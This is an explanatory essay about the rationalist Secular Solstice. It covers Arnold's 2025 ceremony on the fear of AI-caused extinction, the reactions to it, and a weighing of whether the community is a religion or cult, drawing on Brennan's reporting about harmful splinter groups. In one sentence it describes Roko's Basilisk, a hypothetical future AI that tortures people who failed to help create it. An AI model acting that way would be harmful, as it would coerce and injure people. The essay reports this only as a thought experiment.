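The best reply to this came from a commenter who distinguished rejection from hostility. A physics journal rejects the methods of philosophy without insulting philosophers, and a Solstice could reject religion in the same way. That seems right. The organizers can't remove the godless universe without creating a different holiday, but they could give the woman with the torch other opponents. That would please Heninger more than some of the regulars. One commenter recalled that the organizers once found a beautiful church of the right size, but many people objected because its large cross couldn't be moved.

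Heninger's objection to dismantling the sun got more support. One reader who had loved the event thought most of the community would rather leave the sun alone. The reader also worried that a song promising to dismantle it within twenty years, with a computer's help, could encourage recklessness about AI.

### The "Last Solstice" of 2025

For years, Arnold had left most of the planning of the Berkeley ceremony to others. By 2022 he thought that AI would more likely than not destroy humanity, and he felt that the Solstice no longer helped him face this. He thought an honest ceremony would either directly address whether humanity would survive or have someone stand up and say that it would not address the question. In 2025 he took charge of the ceremony and included the question.

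Arnold set out his aims afterwards in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025). He wanted people to be able to grieve in advance, so that a vague fear would have less power over them, and then to see several healthy ways of living with the possibility. He intended the darkness to be deeper and the light brighter than at any previous large Solstice. He did not want to convert anyone. He expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to share his pessimism and thought many others were unsure how to think about the question.

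The evening of 6 December began with a live band and a choir of 28 performing Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life" for an audience of nearly 500. Religion News Service reported that the chandeliers dimmed a notch with each sadder piece, including a speaker's account of having a dead friend's body frozen in the hope of later revival. Then Arnold sat on the edge of the stage in the dark. "Guys," he whispered, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He said this could be the last Solstice, and a song called "The Last Lifeboat" followed.

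After that, the songs grew more defiant as the lights came up. About two hours in, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of the atomic bomb, rewritten to be about AI. Several members of the community then described how they lived in a possibly doomed world, and Yudkowsky advised that going insane over the end of the world "is a skill issue".

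Arnold took unusual care to avoid alienating people. He held three rehearsals, tried to invite people who would dislike the central theme, and rewrote the speeches until they worked better for those guests. Half an hour before the doors opened, he was still revising one speech with someone the dress rehearsal had alienated. He warned people beforehand and told them during the dark section that they could step out. Afterwards he apologized to anyone who had left feeling worse, offered to talk with them, and promised them a refund.

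Some people left halfway through, before the part meant to help them. Arnold decided his biggest mistake was not telling the audience, as the darkness began, that he had worked hard to leave them better off by the end. He later told Religion News Service that a small minority of those who gave feedback felt alienated or annoyed, while many others found the event moving or even healing. He gave no figures, and he was summarizing reviews of his own work. Amanda Luce, an attendee who had worried that the theme would shut out newcomers, wrote that the service "was for us", meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster.

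An attendee who had been moved by the 2022 and 2024 ceremonies had a much worse night. The middle hour brought back grief and anger they thought they had dealt with, and the hopeful ending felt weakly argued beside it. They wrote "Depression as a service" under Arnold's post, though they were glad he had tried the experiment. At the afterparty, they looked for the sessions meant to help people recover but never really found a way in, and they met a vocal few who had come to mock the Solstice. One person there had left the ceremony after ten minutes and come to discuss why, which the attendee admired.

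This is only one person's report, but it fits the concern from the Sunday Assembly research that a ceremony may bond people less if their mood does not recover. Another critic, who had decided not to go, told Arnold that it seemed unhealthy for the community's biggest holiday to reward people for being sad in public. Arnold thought this was a real concern. He considered the community's pessimistic predictions roughly accurate, but said its pessimism had done harm during the Covid pandemic, when many members stayed too cautious for too long.

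### Did he press his beliefs on the audience?

In the same post, Arnold wrote that organizers should not force their beliefs on people, or use a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape what people believe. He said they could build a Solstice around a substantial minority, as long as everyone else still had a worthwhile evening. His model was the 2024 ceremony, which the writer Ozy Brennan had built around the daily lives of people who do not expect to change the future. Some people working on existential risk felt that it wasn't for them, but Arnold still found it meaningful.

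He meant to follow the rule, and much of his preparation did follow it. He rehearsed in front of the people most likely to object, which few organizers do. He spoke of his own belief and didn't ask anyone to adopt it.

But Heninger's point about the 2023 event applies more strongly here. The founder of the holiday told a full theatre, at the most emotional moment of the event, that "we" would probably not survive. He could influence people without arguing for this, because his tears were a sign of what a respected member of the community believed. He had also looked for somebody to say that they were simply not working on existential risk, but the people he approached decided that the mood of the event was wrong for them, so the programme lost lines such as "You don't need to have a Thing To Do." When the mood of a ceremony discourages dissenters from speaking, the audience will see more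 agreement than there is, which is what the 2017 attendee had complained about.

So he probably kept to the rule as far as one person on a stage could, but he may still have changed people's beliefs. His feedback form asked how people experienced the evening, and their answers cannot show whether they went home more afraid of AI than the evidence warranted.

### What followed in 2026

Arnold wrote that repeating the theme every year would be a bad mistake, and other cities had never adopted it. Seattle's organizers had chosen progress as their theme, according to *Seattle Secular Solstice 2025* (2025). They expected more than 100 people at their event, two weeks after Berkeley's. In June 2026 the Bay Area's summer organizers planned a day at a shoreline park in Richmond, California, to celebrate "warmth, light, and community". *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* (2026) said the day would end with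 singing and drumming on a march to the sea to watch the sunset.

In a thread for the winter of 2026, Screwtape described the dark part of a typical ceremony as a time to think about disease, hunger, cold and "worse dangers", without naming AI, and let each city choose its themes. The New York and Boston entries had times and places but no theme.

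## Is the Solstice evidence that the community is a religion or a cult?

People who call the Solstice religious or cultish may mean any of three things. They may mean that the event resembles a church service, which anyone can check by attending a Solstice. They may mean that the community does for its members what a religion does. To show this, a critic would have to look beyond the event to what members believe, whom they turn to in trouble and how they choose their work. Or they may mean that the community is a high-control group, which governs its members' lives, punishes dissent and makes it hard to leave. The best evidence for that would come from people who had disobeyed or left.

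### A church service without a god

Tara Isabella Burton, who writes about religion, joined about 100 people at the 2018 New York ceremony and described it in Religion News Service's *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice*. The audience began by turning east, south, west and north and promising to honour the virtues traditionally linked with each direction. A bearded man in a black robe gave speeches. People stood and called out "I am here" as they committed themselves to improving the world for future generations. Many told Burton they wanted to "hack into the good of religion", meaning they wanted its belonging and shared values without God.

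Burton saw something similar in book clubs, fitness classes and internet fandoms, and ended by asking readers what they set apart as sacred in their own lives, so she wasn't accusing anyone. Five years later, in an essay excerpted in Mosaic's *Silicon Valley's Pseudo-Religious Awakening* (2023), she used the same evening in an argument about a different group, programmers and engineers who had lost faith in technology and turned to mysticism and magic. She was struck that this had started in a subculture that was supposed to stamp out irrational thought. But the most devoted of these people call themselves "postrationalists", so they are weak evidence about the rationalists who stayed.

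Participants mostly accept the comparison with church. Religion News Service reported that one LessWrong user called the Solstice "the most Church Service shaped thing I have ever seen" and that Arnold has earnestly described his role as that of a "village priest". Tchetchetkine said the event felt sacred to her "in a way". Jeff Kaufman, the Boston organizer, has argued that the big public ceremony fills the role of church for atheists, who can't honestly join a religious one.

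The Solstice does resemble a religious ritual, but that is weak evidence of anything sinister, because many harmless groups share the resemblance. In Purdue University's *Church without God*, a sociologist who has spent ten years studying nonreligious communities describes atheist congregations with testimonies, group singing and silent meditation. Cimino's *Schisms, Spirituality and Rituals in American Atheism* reports that secular rituals can create solidarity among atheists, but that the renewed interest in them has also caused divisions.

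In a 2012 argument about humanist chaplains, the biologist and blogger PZ Myers called atheist rituals modelled on religion "a cheat and a waste" and said that ritual takes the place of thought. *High Octane Ritual* (2012), a blog post answering him, conceded that ritual makes ideas harder to abandon, but argued that people will get attached to something anyway, so they had better choose values they want to live by. Myers (2015), in *We can do better than church*, was milder about Sunday Assembly. He denied that atheists have a "church-shaped void" to fill, but he wouldn't tell people who enjoyed the meetings to stay away. Both times he was writing about atheist ritual in general, not about the Solstice, and his complaint that it wastes time is much milder than a charge of cultishness.

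### Does the community work as a religion?

The most sympathetic outside critic is a Christian whose wife partly credits discussions on rationalist websites with her conversion to Catholicism. In Plough's *Simulating Religion* (2018), he writes that the community's AI researchers ask how to make a god responsibly, and its community builders answer, "First, make a church." He connects the Solstice with what rationalists believe about minds. Many of them think a mind is a physical process, so reproducing the process on a computer would reproduce the mind. He suspects they treat holidays the same way, taking the candlelight, closeness and song out of religion, reproducing them among rationalists, and expecting this to produce culture.

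Alex Altair, who has helped organize the Solstice, was intrigued by this comparison. It is funny, but it joins two projects that have little to do with each other. Singing at the Solstice doesn't help anyone build an AI, and many of the singers worry that someone will build one. The essay's better argument is that rationalists work on problems that used to belong to theology, such as what an all-powerful and just being would be like and what kind of eternal future people should want. But rationalists hardly ever give theological answers, and only 3.7% of respondents to the 2016 LessWrong survey cited in the essay were committed theists.

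*Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* does not mention the Solstice. Greg Epstein, who wrote it, is the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, and the 2012 argument that Myers joined was about chaplains like him, so he can hardly object to secular ritual as such. He objects to beliefs, and his main example from LessWrong is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. Epstein calls this "AI hell" and treats it as the largest and most influential belief community devoted to fear of a divine AI. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 survey, in which only 10% of respondents had ever felt any anxiety about the idea. But Yudkowsky did ban discussion of it because it had distressed some readers.

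The philosopher Émile Torres argues more broadly that people who expect AI to destroy humanity and people who want to build it faster are having a "clash of eschatologies" inside one futuristic faith, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks, including rationalism and effective altruism. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the opposing camps share assumptions about technology, but compares this to Republicans and Democrats sharing a belief in voting. Brennan adds that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and is "all for religion" if that makes a community a religion.

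Cade Metz's New York Times article "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", published on 4 August 2025, revived the dispute. It covered both Lighthaven and the Solstice. Eight days later the LessWrong writer Zack Davis interviewed Metz on the record and published the transcript as *My interview with Cade Metz on his reporting* (Davis, 2025). Davis asked why Metz had called the community's concerns about AI "near-religious", and why his audio commentary had said the argument for them was based on faith. Metz answered that members use stronger language themselves. He also said that nobody knows how to get from existing AI to a system that could destroy humanity, so believing in one takes a leap of faith.

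Davis replied that an uncertain argument from evidence is different from faith. He cited measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI models, which found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. He also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who put the danger above 50% and whose view clearly didn't come from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz countered that trends can stop and that many of Hinton's own students disagree with him. These are good reasons to doubt the forecast, but they don't make it religious, so long as the people who hold it would give it up if the evidence changed. One commenter pointed out that many Times readers belong to a religion and might not take "near-religious" as an insult.

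Some rationalists apply the word "religion" to themselves. One LessWrong member argued that a religion is whatever affects people's thoughts and behaviour the way religions do. By this standard, a devout communist in 1950s Moscow with a shrine to Lenin at home was practically religious, and a hockey fan is very slightly so. The writer placed rationalists much closer to the communist than to the hockey fan, because they study a few revered texts, talk a great deal about the end of the world, and some devote their careers to preventing it. The writer also called the Solstice "basically rationalist Christmas".

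One reader, a religious rationalist, replied that this described a movement, such as veganism, and that movements resemble religions because both have to get people to act together. Another quoted Scott Alexander's list of things people have called religions, which included environmentalism, capitalism, Apple and Unix. Someone else asked what anybody would do differently if the answer were yes.

The Solstice is probably only modest evidence that the community is a religion or a cult. The community isn't a religion if religions need gods or the supernatural. A looser definition needs only revered texts, regular gatherings and a purpose that shapes a person's life. By that definition, the community works as a religion for its most committed members, as many political movements do for theirs, but not for casual readers of LessWrong. The Solstice shows that members want a holiday together, but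 their jobs and friendships are much better evidence of how far the community shapes their lives. One commenter in another thread did not consider the Solstice central to LessWrong's culture.

### Ten warning signs

A LessWrong member read Epstein's remarks in the Times article as an accusation that rationalism is a cult, and wrote a post denying it. The writer went through a list of ten warning signs, chosen because it was the first Google result.

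The writer rejected nine of the ten signs. No leader can give rationalists orders, and publishing a good criticism of a popular writer is one of the quickest ways to gain status. Effective altruists have run a contest with prizes for the best criticisms of their own movement. People who leave and call themselves postrationalists usually keep their rationalist friends. The writer accepted one sign, that followers feel they can never be good enough, and admitted to feeling this too.

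Most of these answers are reasonable, but one rests on a misreading. The list's seventh sign is that books, articles or programmes document a group's abuses. The writer took this to mean a group's complaints about its own mistreatment and replied that rationalists seldom make any. The community does show this sign, because Brennan published an investigation of abusive groups among rationalists that same August. The writer also confidently claimed that the community had isolated incidents of abuse but no pattern, which is hard to maintain after reading Brennan.

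One commenter said the argument proved too much, since every Mormon also believes from the inside that Mormonism is not a cult, while many former Mormons disagree. The same commenter thought point-by-point defences made rationalists look worse, because groups that win acceptance tend to fit in with their neighbours and take loud offence at insults. Another reply was that an actual cult would attack its accuser.

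A newcomer who had spent time in Berkeley wrote that the post's denials were too insistent, and would have trusted it more if it had admitted to some worrying habits. Readers upvoted this comment, and someone cited the upvotes as proof that the community was not a cult. But another member, who had grown up in a strict religion, recalled that its evangelists were told to listen warmly to other people's doubts while having none themselves. The member called rationalism a secular religion that was easy to leave but had "spawned cults". Someone else suggested that rationalist spaces attract people who have escaped one cult and may fall into another.

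### The groups that did do harm

For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people connected with rationalist groups that held very strange beliefs, as well as others who remembered the community's early days. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen of these small groups, some of which harmed nobody. The best known are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. Others include Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader had great power over its members, and Leverage Research, an independent research organization where some teams came to believe in demons.

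Most of the interviewees thought beliefs were the main cause. Rationalists admire people who take an idea seriously, which means acting on everything it implies, and this is dangerous when the idea is wrong. The Zizians had argued for years for a version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened, and Brennan thinks they simply acted on it. This explanation is partly guesswork, because the group has no former members to ask. At Leverage, researchers developed a theory meant to explain the whole mind and then tried to live by it. Several people told Brennan that if human extinction is at stake, almost any sacrifice can seem justified and small quarrels can seem enormously important.

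Brennan thinks the Sequences are partly to blame because they implicitly suggest that a reader can learn to think better, fix their life and join the few people who will shape the future. This appeals most to people who are ill, poor or lonely, who will also find it hardest to leave a bad group. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed and believed completely in the cause when he moved into an early rationalist group house, but his housemates helped him learn to program and he recovered. Brennan concludes that vulnerability alone is not enough to cause a bad outcome.

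A group's daily activities mattered more. Groups that wrote software or built things tended to stay healthy, while the harmful ones held tense conversations about each other's psychology for up to ten hours at a time. Isolation made the harm worse. Leverage's researchers lived, worked and dated within the organization, which also supplied their meals and transport and helped them through breakdowns. Some were helpless in the outside world after they left.

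Brennan does not name public ritual as a cause. The article never mentions the Solstice, and the only rituals it describes are the occult ones that factions at Leverage used against each other. This counts in the ceremony's favour, but Brennan is not a neutral witness. Brennan is a rationalist, and says in the article that the interviewees included exes and "the dad of my kid's best friend". Arnold notes in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* that Brennan had led the Bay Area Solstice eight months before the article, which does not mention this. Someone who has recently run a ceremony may be slow to suspect it. But Brennan is hard on the Sequences and on the community's ideals, so the article does not whitewash the community in general.

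There may still be an indirect connection. Brennan thinks early rationalist writing encouraged people to see themselves as lone heroes defying an uncaring world, which is close to the plot of "Brighter Than Today". The Solstice also dwells on the enormous stakes that the interviewees said made people grandiose or desperate. Brennan advises rationalists not to treat a life as pointless if it isn't spent on AI safety, which fits the theme of the 2024 ceremony.

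### The Solstice as a test of control

The ceremony itself meets almost none of the criteria for a high-control group. It takes one evening a year, and nobody has to go. The only requests made of the audience are to sing and, in New York in 2018, to make a vague promise to improve the world.

No single person runs the Solstice. Cody Wild organized the 2018 Bay Area event by herself, according to *Bay Solstice 2019 Retrospective*, and three other people took over the next year. One of them, the creative director, had "dictatorial control" over the arc, but somebody else settled every other dispute, and the job lasted a single season. Scott Alexander ran the 2022 event, and Tchetchetkine, Brennan and Arnold each shaped one of the next three. Screwtape notes that local organizers in other cities choose their own themes. Arnold does have unusual influence as the founder. He was able to take the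 ceremony back in 2025, and few other members could probably have done so as easily.

How a group treats its critics is a better test than whether it invites criticism, since the strict religion described above invited it too. Jeffrey Heninger published *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* under his own name while living and working among the people he was criticizing. In a high-control group, this would have put his home and job at risk, but his readers argued with him civilly. The treatment of one well-liked critic doesn't show how the community would treat an awkward one, but it is what we would expect if dissent were safe.

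The community's shared texts and prophecy of catastrophe are the features that look most like a cult from outside. Members seem fairly free to disagree with the texts. The LessWrong member who considers rationalism a religion says that disagreeing with the Sequences is "somewhat taboo", but the one who denies that it is a cult has never met a rationalist who had no complaints about Yudkowsky. Organizers also rewrite the songs. According to Plough, a hymn to science called "The Word of God" originally had the refrain that humans wrote the Bible and God wrote the rocks, and Arnold later removed both God and the Bible.

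The prophecy is more serious because it can change what people do with their lives, but people do not have to believe it to belong. Tchetchetkine, who helps direct the choir, told Religion News Service that she was "not as doomy as Ray", and Arnold did not expect most of the 2025 audience to share his pessimism.

The strongest argument for the charge is how much some people could lose by leaving the community, which has little to do with the singing. Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate and to have several friends who aren't rationalists. This can be difficult in Berkeley, where a person may work at an AI safety nonprofit, rent a room in a group house and have met nearly all their friends through the community. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that people don't usually live at Lighthaven, but somebody who fell out with the community could still lose a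 great deal at once. One of the twelve guests in the Copenhagen living room would probably lose only the December gathering.

The Solstice did not create these ties, though it may strengthen them. It is meant to give people a sense of what Arnold calls "your people", and those who find that have more to lose by leaving. It is hard to say how much more, because the claim that postrationalists keep their old friends comes from a member defending the community, and Brennan's interviews covered the small groups that went wrong, not the thousands of people around them. Researchers could ask former members in a survey whether they lost work, housing or friends when they left.
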